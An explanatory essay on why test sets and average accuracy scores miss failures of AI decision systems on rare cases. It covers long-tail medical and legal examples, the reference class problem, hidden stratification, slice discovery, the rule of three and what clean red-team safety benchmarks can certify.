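# Evaluating AI decision systems on cases too rare to appear in test data

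## When a case is missing from the test data

Employers, lenders, courts, hospitals and welfare agencies now use software to help make decisions about individuals. A program may suggest a diagnosis, score a loan application, or tell someone which benefits to claim. Some of these programs follow rules written by people. Others are classifiers, which learn from past cases how to sort new ones. The most recent are language models, which write answers to questions asked in ordinary text. The term *decision system* covers all software that makes, recommends or informs a decision about an individual.

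Before a decision system goes into use, its developers normally score it on a *test set*, a collection of cases that each have a *reference answer*, which the developers treat as correct. This might be a diagnosis that later tests confirmed or a ruling that survived an appeal. The developers compare the system's outputs with the reference answers and publish an *aggregate metric*, a single number averaged over every case. The most familiar is accuracy, the share of cases the system got right.

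This number is quite informative for a typical person, but much less so for someone whose circumstances appear nowhere in the test set. Each unusual circumstance is rare, but there are so many different ones that together they make up a sizeable share of all cases, known as the *long tail*. *Understanding the High Prevalence of Low-Prevalence Chronic Disease Combinations* (Rezaee, LeRoy and colleagues, 2013) cites an example from Medicare, the US public health insurance programme that mostly serves people over 65. A count found more than two million disease combinations among about 32 million Medicare patients. The less common combinations accounted for about 32% of the patients, or roughly five people per combination, and as much as 79% of the spending.

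Suppose a system decides one million cases a year, such as benefit claims or hospital referrals, and its developers tested it on 10,000 past cases drawn at random. If one case in 100,000 involves some particular circumstance, the system will meet about ten such cases every year, but the chance that the test set contains at least one is a little under 10%. Any accuracy figure the developers publish will therefore most likely come from a test with no such cases.

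### Three ways to be absent

Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) reviewed the literature in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* and found that researchers do not agree on how to define the long tail. Some define it by how often a fact occurs in the training data, others by whose knowledge is unrepresented. The paper's own taxonomy sorts rare knowledge by subject: languages and dialects, cultures, specialist fields, and time. For someone designing a test, the reason a case is missing matters more, because it determines whether anyone could collect that case.

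Sometimes the category is well known but has very few people in it. Medicine has many such categories. *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 10,000 rare diseases have been identified so far. *Consumer Data is Key to Artificial Intelligence Value* describes even rarer "nano-rare" diseases, which affect fewer than 30 known people or arise from a mutation unique to one patient. If a disease has only twelve recorded patients, developers can add all twelve to the test set but no more. A system that misdiagnoses one such patient in five would still get all twelve right about 7% of the time.

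A person can also be rare because of an unusual combination of traits that are each common. A form with 20 yes-or-no questions allows 2^20, or 1,048,576, different sets of answers. Each set is a *profile*, meaning the description of a case at a chosen level of detail, and two people with the same description share a profile. The invented system's 10,000 test cases cover less than 1% of those profiles, and even a full year of its cases could not cover them all.

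Real features are correlated, so people cluster in a small part of this space and coverage is better than the raw count suggests. *Which chronic diseases and disease combinations are specific to multimorbidity*, a German study of multiple illness in the elderly, covered 46 chronic conditions. Its data contained 99% of the 15,180 possible sets of three conditions, but only 60.7% of the 1,370,754 possible sets of five. Even these percentages make coverage look better than it is, because a single patient with ten conditions contributes 120 sets of three and 252 sets of five. A complete yes-or-no record of all 46 conditions allows about 70 trillion profiles, which is more than the number of patients in any health system.

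Rezaee and colleagues list several ways a rare combination can arise. A patient may have two uncommon illnesses, such as multiple sclerosis and schizophrenia, or several common ones, for which they give the example of high blood pressure, high blood fats, chronic back pain and depression. That example is probably not very rare, because the first three form the most frequent triple in the German data, at 12.1% of the patients with multiple illnesses. Common illnesses can still form rare combinations, though. Rare combinations also occur in language. Badhe and colleagues report that models often do poorly on text that switches between two languages, and attribute this to the rarity of the mixture, since the models know the component parts.

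A case may also be missing because nobody has described it yet. Before 2020, no patient record had a code for COVID-19, so no test set, however large, could have included it. Badhe and colleagues use "new tail" for facts that arise after a model's training data ends. The legal equivalent is a *case of first impression*, which Nolo defines as one that presents a new question for legal interpretation, at least within the court's jurisdiction. It may concern a recently passed law or one that people rarely use.

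The philosopher Friedrich Waismann thought that no amount of care could close this gap, because of what he called *open texture*. In a passage quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, he writes that "we cannot foresee completely all the possible circumstances" in which a statement is true or false. His examples were deliberately outlandish (a gigantic cat, a friend who disappears, radioactive gold), and in each he expected people to hesitate over what to say. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law, where it means that courts and officials must decide how to treat some conduct as it comes up. A developer can write down a missing combination of known features in advance, but when a circumstance is undescribed, the input form has no field for the relevant fact.

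Many systems handle new combinations well, so a case's absence from the test set does not mean that the system will fail on it. Systems can also fail on people who are well represented. In *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, Cen and Raghavan (2022) argue, against a common view, that poor representation in the training data is only one of several reasons a person may be an exception to a learned rule. If it were the only reason, they point out, exceptions would be fairly predictable and easy to handle. A model may also be too simple for the pattern it is meant to capture, or its users may apply it in a setting unlike the one it learned from, such as when a model trained on American criminal cases is used in Britain. In other cases, the deciding fact is missing from the record. For example, a computer science department that admits graduate students on their undergraduate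 major and grades alone will turn away qualified applicants who studied something else and then worked in the field, because they look just like unqualified applicants in its data.

### Rare inputs and rare outputs

In all of these cases the *input*, the person's situation, is rare. A language model can also produce a rare *output* from an ordinary input, such as a bad answer, once in a great many tries, to a question it otherwise answers well.

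This happens because a language model builds its answer one fragment of text at a time, usually picking each fragment at random from a list of likely continuations. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, therefore treat the model as a random process in which the question stays fixed and the answer varies. They warn that answers so unlikely that testers would almost never see them will appear regularly at the volume of public use. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) measured the effect, at failure rates that were not especially low, by running the same prompts many times. Estimated reliability was about 94.6% with the model's randomness setting at zero and about 92.4% at one. Testers who ran each prompt only a few times substantially underestimated the risk.

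Some notation helps separate the two kinds of rarity. Let p(x) be the share of cases with input x, and q(x) the probability that the system answers x badly. (q(x) is close to what Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces a given unwanted behaviour.) The overall failure rate is then the sum of p(x) × q(x) over all inputs. Suppose ten people a year bring the invented system a situation it always gets wrong, and 100,000 people a year ask it a routine question it gets wrong once in 10,000 tries. Each problem produces ten failures a year, so both add the same amount to the overall rate. But someone with the routine question can ask again and will almost certainly get a good answer, while the ten people in the unusual situation will get a bad answer however many times they ask.

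Repeated runs can separate random slips from consistent errors. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on small language models. The study took school arithmetic problems, generated about 100,000 variants of each by changing names and numbers, and scored the majority answer over repeated runs. Voting removed most of the random slips, and the remaining failures were heavily concentrated in particular variants. In a problem about a juggler, about 82% of one model's failures came from variants in which the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. When asked for two sevenths of 84, the model repeatedly answered 12 instead of 24. An input can defeat a system without looking unusual to a person, and nobody looking for strange cases would have picked out two sevenths.

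Both kinds of failure become serious when a system handles many cases. A system that is right 99.9% of the time makes about 1,000 mistakes in a million cases, and one that is right 99.999% of the time makes about ten.

### The reference class problem

Whether a particular person is missing from a test set depends on how finely she is described. A woman whose claim goes to the invented system has 10,000 counterparts in the test set if she is described only as a claimant. She may have 40 if she is described as a claimant over 50 with epilepsy, and she has none if the description also includes working nights and looking after a disabled brother. The system's error rate might be 1% for the first group and 8% for the second, but it can't be measured for the third because the test set has no such cases. All three descriptions are true of her, so it is unclear which one gives the chance that the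 system is wrong about her.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a story about a rodeo. Of 1,000 people who attended, only ten paid. Ten of those attending were Boy Scouts, and nine of them paid; three were Canadians, and two of them paid. Alfred is the only Canadian scout. The probability that he sneaked in is 99% if he counts as a member of the crowd, 10% if he counts as a scout and 33% if he counts as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the numbers do settle the matter. If Alfred had not paid, nine other scouts and two other Canadians would have, which is one payer too many. Changing ten payers to eleven repairs the story and leaves the percentages almost as they were.)

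Using the most specific description available doesn't work because, as Roth and Tolbert note, a class that must match a person in every respect will be empty. Somebody has to decide which differences to ignore. Training a model still involves this choice, since in Roth and Tolbert's view training amounts to finding such groupings automatically.

Doctors meet the reference class problem in practice. Stern (2010), in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*, reviewed evidence that valid methods of predicting medical risk can give very different figures for the same patient. Stern argues that a patient may have no single true risk, in which case the differences are not just statistical noise around a true value. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist interpretations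 of probability each face their own form of the problem, so switching between them does little to avoid it.

*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". It treats a probability as the output of a prediction method, and a method is good if it is calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about, meaning that its predicted probabilities for a set add up to the number of events that occur in it. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so one picks the method that suits one's purpose. This is a reasonable answer for an agency planning its budget, but it does much less for the woman with epilepsy, because a set with one member offers almost nothing to check. The paper grants that for a few grave decisions, such as the choice of a breast cancer treatment, calibration on such a small set is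 too much to hope for. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that one cannot know that a score means the same thing for individuals in different groups without already having an answer to the reference class problem for those individuals.

Large numbers help somewhat, because if two models disagree about many people, those people form a group big enough to check against real outcomes, and the check will show that at least one model is wrong. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proves that repeatedly correcting the models with such checks brings them close to agreement on nearly everyone. The paper then considers Kasey, who belongs to the 1% on whom the models still differ. The proof doesn't establish his true probability, only that few people are in his position. For the invented system, 1% is 10,000 people a year. The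 paper also notes that agreement doesn't guarantee that the models are right about the other 99%.

### Too few cases and no agreed answer

The first of two basic obstacles to testing a system on people like these is the shortage of cases. Describing a person in more detail makes the comparison group more relevant but smaller, until nobody is left in it.

The other difficulty is that there may be no agreed right answer to score against, even for cases that doctors have solved. Reese and colleagues used the diagnoses recorded in published case reports as their reference answers. They had software match the models' answers to a standard catalogue of diseases, partly because human scoring is so inconsistent. In an earlier study of 80 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, two scorers agreed on only 66% of scores. Scorers can disagree about whether a related diagnosis counts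 as correct. In one of those records, the final diagnosis was a heart attack associated with pregnancy, and a model's list included peripartum cardiomyopathy, a different heart condition that also follows delivery.

The reference answer may be wrong for unusual combinations. Rezaee and colleagues give the example of a patient with type 2 diabetes and Alzheimer's disease, who may be a poor candidate for the strict blood sugar control that suits other diabetics. A test based on the diabetes guideline would mark a sensible recommendation for this patient as an error. Guidelines for two illnesses can also contradict each other, which gives the scorer two reference answers for one patient. In a legal case of first impression, there is no reference answer until the court rules. The court may consider decisions from courts elsewhere but is not bound by them, so a tester could not rely on even another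 state's ruling on the same question to set the reference answer in advance.

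## Why average scores hide failures on rare cases

An overall accuracy figure is a weighted sum. Suppose a tester divides the test set into *subgroups*, sets of cases that share a stated feature, so that every case belongs to exactly one. If subgroup g makes up a share w(g) of the cases, and the system is right on a share a(g) of that subgroup, then

overall accuracy = w(1) × a(1) + w(2) × a(2) + w(3) × a(3) + …

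with one term for each subgroup. No subgroup can move the total by more than its own share. Say the invented system's 10,000 test cases include 50 people with some uncommon circumstance, and the system is wrong about all 50 and right about everyone else. Its accuracy is 0.995 × 100% + 0.005 × 0%, or 99.5%. A rival system that scattered 50 errors at random would also score 99.5%. Yet a person with the uncommon circumstance would nearly always get a right answer from the rival and would never get one from the first system. In a year of one million cases, that affects about 5,000 people.

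The weight each kind of case gets in an average score depends on who assembled the test set. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC*, Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 describe 1,000 rivers and used software to check each stated fact against Wikipedia. The software found support for 74% of the facts about the 81 most viewed rivers, 63% for the 200 in the middle and 50% for the 719 least viewed, for an average of 55%. But each group attracts about a third of all page views for rivers. Weighted by views, the average would be about 62%, which is probably closer to what people looking up rivers would experience. Similarly, two benchmarks for rare disease diagnosis can give the same system different scores just because they include different mixes of diseases.

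### Averaging over cases or over categories

One common remedy is to score each category separately and then average the scores, so that a disease with five patients counts as much as one with five thousand. *SNOMED CT Concept Recommendation from Masked Clinical Context* (2026) tested software that suggests codes for clinical notes from a standard catalogue of medical terms. The best method included the right code in its first ten suggestions (top-10 recall) in 43.9% of cases for codes that appeared in more than ten training notes, 16.6% for codes in three to ten, and 7.7% for codes in one or two. Weighting these three groups equally lowers the average from 33.4% over all 12,809 test cases to 22.8%, which is still about three times the recall for the rarest codes.

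Averaging over categories can mislead just as badly, by hiding failures on common cases. Suppose a test set has 9,010 cases of one common condition and ten cases of each of 99 rare ones. A system that recognises only the common condition scores 90.1% when averaged over cases and 1% when averaged over conditions. A system that recognises every rare condition but always misses the common one scores 9.9% over cases and 99% over conditions, though it fails about nine patients in ten. Category averages are also noisy, since one answer changes a ten-case condition's score by ten percentage points. They also depend on how conditions are defined, since a disease split into five subtypes counts five times.

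### Why models do worse on rare cases

This would matter little if systems did equally well on rare and common cases, but Feldman (2019) gives an influential theoretical argument that they won't. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman set out to explain why neural networks do best when they fit almost every training example, including odd and mislabelled ones. Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle and background into a few common subpopulations and a great many rare ones.

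In a training set of n examples, many subpopulations will appear exactly once. Some of these are so rare that the model will almost never encounter them again, so learning them has almost no benefit. Others have a frequency of around one in n, and together they make up a substantial share of future cases. A learner can't tell from a single example which kind of subpopulation it came from, so it has to memorise all of these examples to do well on the useful ones.

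Feldman measures how much a model memorises a training example by retraining without it and comparing how often the model labels it correctly. If the model is right 95% of the time when the example is included and 30% of the time when it isn't, the memorisation value is 0.65. Feldman also estimates how much not memorising raises the error rate. In an illustration with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation. In a ten-class problem where the best learner errs about 15% of the time, failing to fit those examples adds about 7 percentage points to the error rate.

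So the answer a person with a rare circumstance receives may depend on whether one similar case was in the training data. Feldman's results also imply that compressing a model, or training it to protect the privacy of people in the data, can reduce accuracy more for rare subgroups than for common ones, because both limit memorisation.

The argument assumes that a learner can't work out the answers for rare subpopulations from the rest of the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, says it is unclear how far this kind of theory applies to more typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends the theory, arguing that memorised rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of features. This would help people whose traits are each familiar to the model but whose combination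 of traits is new.

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao and colleagues (2024) counted how often concepts appeared in the training data of models that link images with text. They compared these counts with the models' "zero-shot" performance, meaning performance on tasks for which the models had no specific training. Equal improvements in performance required exponentially more examples of a concept. For example, if performance rose by a certain amount when the number of examples went from 100 to 1,000, it would take 10,000 examples for performance to rise by that amount again.

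Both of these results are older, and the best models now get far more facts right. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) notes that leading models increasingly give the same answers to common factual questions, so it uses rare facts as a harder test. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to study whether models lack rare facts or fail to retrieve them. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the missing answer. They tested whether it could recall the fact by asking four differently worded questions without the passage, and the model had to answer each of the four correctly most of the time.

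Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. Of the stored facts, it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular ones but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Letting the model reason before answering added 11.3 points for popular facts and 20.1 for rare ones. Subtracting these gains from the earlier failure rates leaves the model failing on about 17% of the rare facts it has stored and 4% of the popular ones. The gap is smaller in percentage points, but the model now fails on rare facts about 4 times as often as on popular ones, up from about 2.4 times. Because all the facts come from Wikipedia, even the rare ones are fairly prominent.

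The tests may exaggerate the gap. When Braslavski and colleagues checked GPT-5's claims against only a river's own Wikipedia page, GPT-5 scored 24 points lower on rivers with the least viewed pages than on those with the most viewed. When the checking software could also use Wikipedia search results, the difference fell to 13 points. Short articles leave out true facts, so a checker that relies on them marks those facts as unsupported. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard never reached hurricane strength, and the software found support for this only when it could also use other pages that linked to the storm's article.

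Rarity matters less on some tasks. *BCL* (2026) tested two small language models on information extraction, which means picking out items such as names from a text. Scores on frequent and rare items generally differed by no more than one or two points out of 100, probably because the answer is in the text given to the model, so it relies little on what it memorized in training.

Frequency can also lead a model to learn a shortcut. Badhe and colleagues note that a model can often reduce its training error by guessing whatever is typical, for instance that someone born in 18th-century France was a peasant. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) found that larger countries tend to be mentioned more often in one model's training text, with a correlation of 0.62 on logarithmic scales. A model could therefore compare the sizes of two countries fairly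 well by picking the one mentioned more often. Its average score would be respectable, but it would make mistakes on large countries that people seldom write about.

### Hidden stratification

A tester can report a subgroup's accuracy only if someone has recorded which cases belong to it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls it *hidden stratification* when a labelled class contains unrecognised subsets that affect a model's performance. A "lung cancer" label, for example, covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan.

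A radiologist labelled the fractures in a set of hip X-rays by type. A model detected 98.1% of all 643 fractures, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (breaks in the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Doctors would most want help with these cases, since a severely displaced fracture is hard to miss.

Their chest X-ray example is more worrying. The model was meant to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Its overall AUC, the probability that it ranks a random scan with the condition above a random scan without it, was 0.87. The radiologist reviewed the errors and found that many of the missed cases were patients without a chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The model therefore performed much worse on patients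 whose lives might depend on a diagnosis than on those whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated.

The subset on which a model does poorly can be large. In a set of limb X-rays, degenerative joint disease made up 43% of the abnormal cases, and the model's AUC was 0.76 on this subset, compared with 0.91 overall. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues link the lower score to subtle visual signs and poor labels. The original labels had marked only 60% of the cases with this disease as abnormal.

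They describe two ways people can look for such subsets. Experts can list and label the important subtypes in advance, but only those they think of. They can also look for patterns in the errors, as happened with the drains, but a very rare subtype may produce too few errors for anyone to notice. More routinely recorded data would help only partly. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically relevant failures don't always correspond to the information developers have most readily available, and *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) gives the example of image properties that never enter a clinical record.

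### Finding failing subgroups automatically

Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search, an approach called *slice discovery* (a slice is a subgroup). *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a clear example. It first converts every test case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases get similar numbers. Its embeddings place images and phrases in the same space, with each picture near the words that describe it.

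Domino then clusters the cases using their embeddings, their correct labels, and the model's predictions, so that a cluster tends to hold similar cases that the model gets wrong in the same way. A setting controls how much weight the errors get relative to the similarity. Finally, Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster, subtracts the average for the whole class, and finds the phrase closest to the result. If a model predicts birds in images of empty skies, the phrase should be something like "sky".

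Testing a method for finding the subgroups on which a model does poorly requires cases where those subgroups are already known. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, each with a model that did worse on a particular subgroup. In some settings, they made that subgroup rare, at 1% to 10% of its class. Domino, a method for finding such subgroups, recovered 36% of the underperforming subgroups, while earlier methods recovered at most 23%.

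*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods for finding blindspots, including Domino. On simple artificial pictures of shapes, the methods found 43% to 88% of the planted failures. On real photographs, they found 9% to 48%, even with a more lenient standard for success. Results were worse when a model had several failures at once, and most methods had more trouble with narrowly defined subgroups, which are the rare ones.

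Newer methods do better under favourable conditions. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) looks for failing subgroups in models that first predict features a person can understand, such as hair colour, and then base their answer on those features. For each known failing subgroup, the paper measured how many of the ten most typical members of the best-matching cluster belonged to that subgroup. The average was between 78% and 100% across four datasets, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. The method also separates errors in recognising features from errors in combining them. In a dataset of faces, about 1.5% of the men had blond hair and did not have a big nose, compared with about 22% of the women. The model recognised these men's features correctly but still got their sex wrong. However, each dataset had only two known failing subgroups, and the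 method needs feature labels complete enough to describe the failure.

The choice of embedding is a weak point. Many methods look for failures using the tested model's own internal representation, but *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* points out that training teaches a model to ignore variation that seems irrelevant to its task. The representation being searched may therefore lack the feature behind a failure. Consistent with this, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that on photographs, embeddings from separate models beat the tested model's own by nearly 15 points, though the difference was much smaller where the model had learned to rely on a misleading feature.

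Even a convincing cluster can mislead, because the program selects cases partly for being errors. Plumb and colleagues imagine a model that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that returns only the other 10% makes it look as though the model always fails on such pictures. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 people clusters from two methods, asked them to describe where the model fails, and checked the descriptions on a new sample of matching images. People were right more often with the clusters than with a random selection of errors. But the number of images in a cluster that fitted a person's description was not significantly related to whether the description was correct, and different people often described the same cluster differently.

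*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) treats a discovered cluster as a hypothesis and checks it by gathering all the cases that fit its description. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) has a person confirm which cases belong to the cluster during the search. Both approaches need cases with known answers. Slice discovery can show that 50 people in a test set share a problem, but it can't find a group when the test set contains only one such person or none.

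### The worst of many small subgroups

A tester who knows which traits matter could skip the search and report accuracy for every subgroup, but the number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of traits. With 20 yes-or-no traits, there are 1,140 ways to choose three. If each trait is present in 10% of people and the traits are independent, a test set of 10,000 people will include an average of only ten who have any given three. Guarantees that cover many subgroups at once therefore tend to apply only to large subgroups.

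Small subgroups have noisy scores, so the lowest of many will look bad even if nothing is wrong. Suppose a system is right 90% of the time in each of 100 separate subgroups. The table gives the chance that a subgroup scores 70% or lower by bad luck alone.

| Cases per subgroup | Chance for one subgroup chosen in advance | Chance for at least one of the 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7% | 99.9% |
| 20 | 1.1% | 68% |
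| 50 | 0.007% | 0.7% |

With 20 cases per subgroup, a tester who reports the lowest-scoring subgroup will more often than not report an accuracy of 70% or less, even though the system is as accurate for that subgroup as for any other. The subgroup's expected score on new cases is 90%.

Real failures are also easy to miss or mismeasure when there are few rare cases to test. If a model detects about 34 of 38 subtle hip fractures, the usual 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 75% to 97%. A hospital might reasonably accept a model at the top of that range and reject one at the bottom.

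*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) proposes a way to avoid mistaking chance differences in error rates for real ones. The procedure splits the test cases in half and, in one half, compares error rates between cases with and without each property. It then shuffles the property labels many times to see how large a difference chance alone can produce. If a property's difference is larger than chance would likely produce, the other half must also show a difference of at least ten points in the same direction. In a test where Claude Haiku 4.5 had to look up codes in linked tables, the procedure confirmed six differences. The three largest all shrank in the second half, from 67 to 48 points, 55 to 42 and 44 to 34, as expected for results picked partly for their size.

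This cautious procedure misses most moderate failures. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits with the same sample sizes as their own, 115 to 160 questions, and planted one property that raised the error rate. When the property raised the rate from 40% to 55%, the procedure confirmed it less than 10% of the time. The difference had to reach 36 to 47 percentage points before the procedure caught the property in about 80% of simulations, even though the affected subgroup made up half of all cases.

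## What a test set can say about cases it does not contain

If a circumstance affects a share p of people, a randomly drawn case lacks it with probability 1 − p. A test set of n independent draws therefore contains no such case with probability (1 − p)^n. The developers of the invented system would need about 69,000 cases, instead of 10,000, to have a 50% chance of including at least one person with a circumstance that affects 1 in 100,000 people. They would need about 300,000 for a 95% chance.

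| How common the circumstance is | Chance that 520 cases miss it | 2,100 cases | 10,000 cases | 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

The same arithmetic applies to failures. If the left column is the system's failure rate, each of the other columns gives the chance that a test of that size produces no failures.

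### The rule of three

Suppose the invented system gets all 10,000 test cases right. Its observed failure rate is zero, and so is the usual margin of error, because the textbook formula calculates the margin from the observed rate. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) warns that the common approximate methods can't be applied when no failures have been observed. An evaluator can instead work out which failure rates would have made a test with no failures unlikely.

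A system with failure rate p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

where the last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. This is the *rule of three*, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983 in a paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* For 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million cases. If the true rate were any higher, the test would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

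Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule of three to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The rule puts the upper limit on the event rate at 3/n after n clean trials, and they advise using it for more than 30 patients. The exact limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), is always slightly lower. After 20 clean trials it is 13.9%, while the rule gives 15%. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for assessing AI systems, uses the exact formula to calculate that 29 clean trials put the rate below 10%, 299 below 1% and 2,995 below 0.1%. Some statisticians replace the 5% in the formula with 2.5%, as does *single event*, a note on a University of York web page, which raises the limit to about 3.7/n.

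The method also works when a test has a few failures. The limit is the failure rate at which a test would produce that many failures or fewer only 5% of the time. One failure in 10,000 tests gives a limit of about 470 in a million, and two give about 630 in a million. Evaluators can therefore calculate a limit for one serious kind of mistake, such as stopping the benefits of someone entitled to them, even if the system makes many ordinary mistakes.

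The limit applies to the underlying rate, and the rate observed in a new sample can exceed it. *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen, 2009) criticises people who treat three as a reasonable maximum for the number of future events. If the true rate were 300 in a million, another 10,000 cases would contain three failures on average, but more than three about 35% of the time.

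The limit is also an average over everyone, so a perfect score on 10,000 cases does not rule out a system that fails every person in some rare circumstances. In a year of one million cases, 300 failures could come from 30 different circumstances, each affecting ten people, with the system wrong about all ten.

### What a clean benchmark can certify

AI companies often report results on safety benchmarks, which are sets of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites. A model that safely answers all 520 prompts in AdvBench, one of the best known, could still have a failure rate as high as 0.57%, or one in 174. For the largest of the eight, with 2,100 prompts, the upper limit is 0.14%. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, more than any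 of the eight contains.

Kaur calls it *false certification* when a system with an unacceptable failure rate passes a test without a single failure. A model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench without a failure and a 12% chance of doing so on the largest suite. If the model fails on 1 in 100 prompts, 299 prompts are enough to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites have at least that many.

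Kaur therefore rejects the view that such benchmarks are close to worthless. One of the paper's calculations compares a given failure rate with half that rate. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, a run of 520 prompts with no failures multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by about 14. If they are 0.1% and 0.05%, it multiplies them by only 1.3. In that second case, a single failure would be stronger evidence than a clean run, since it multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by about 1.5. At 1% and 0.5%, however, a single failure in 520 prompts still favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would be expected to fail about five times.

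All of this assumes the test cases are independent, but they often come in families, such as rewordings of one prompt or several scans of one patient. If a system gets one member of a family right, it will probably get the others right too, so they add less information than the same number of unrelated cases. The standard correction divides the number of test cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases per family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the invented system's 10,000 cases are equivalent to about 2,900 independent ones, and the limit on its failure rate after a clean test rises from 300 to about 1,000 in a million. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, though clustering always makes a clean result by luck more likely.

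Testers also have to say what they are counting. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The testers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced at least one harmful answer. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive answers, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't work out the rate per answer.

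The other assumption is that the test cases come from the population that will use the system. Kaur gives an extreme counterexample in which a system always fails one group of people, who are almost absent from the test set but make up nearly all of the users. A test with no failures then puts no limit on the failure rate in use. A tester needs some assumption that links the two populations. For instance, if no kind of case is more than ten times as common in use as in testing, the limit of 300 in a million becomes 3,000 in a million.

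Kaur also compared the prompts in AdvBench and a similar benchmark with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where identical texts score 1, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 or 0.19 to each other but only about 0.06 to the real queries. This is perhaps unsurprising for prompts designed to provoke harm, and Kaur notes that they might still resemble real attackers' prompts. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) states the limits of its result well. It recorded no false positives across 20 components, but reported an exact upper limit of 13.9% on the false-positive rate and added that this was no guarantee for untested types of component.

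### Estimating the share of unseen profiles

A tester may also want to know how many future cases will have profiles that the test set lacks. The total probability of those profiles is the *missing mass*. I. J. Good and Alan Turing found a way to estimate it from the sample alone while they were working on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War, and Good published the method in 1953.

Imagine drawing one more case after the first n, which makes n + 1 in total. The last case has a new profile exactly when that profile occurs only once among the n + 1. Since the draws are independent and come from one population, any of the n + 1 cases could equally well have been the last. The chance that the last case is new therefore equals the expected number of profiles that occur once among the n + 1, divided by n + 1. The tester has only n cases, so the Good-Turing estimate uses those:

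estimated missing mass = number of profiles seen exactly once / n

Algebra gives nearly the same result. A profile with probability p appears exactly once in n draws with probability n × p × (1 − p)^(n − 1). Adding this over all profiles and dividing by n gives the sum of p × (1 − p)^(n − 1), which is the expected missing mass after n − 1 draws. *Forking* (2026) gives the exact identity. Using n cases in place of n + 1 causes an average error of at most 1/n, or 0.01 percentage points for 10,000 cases.

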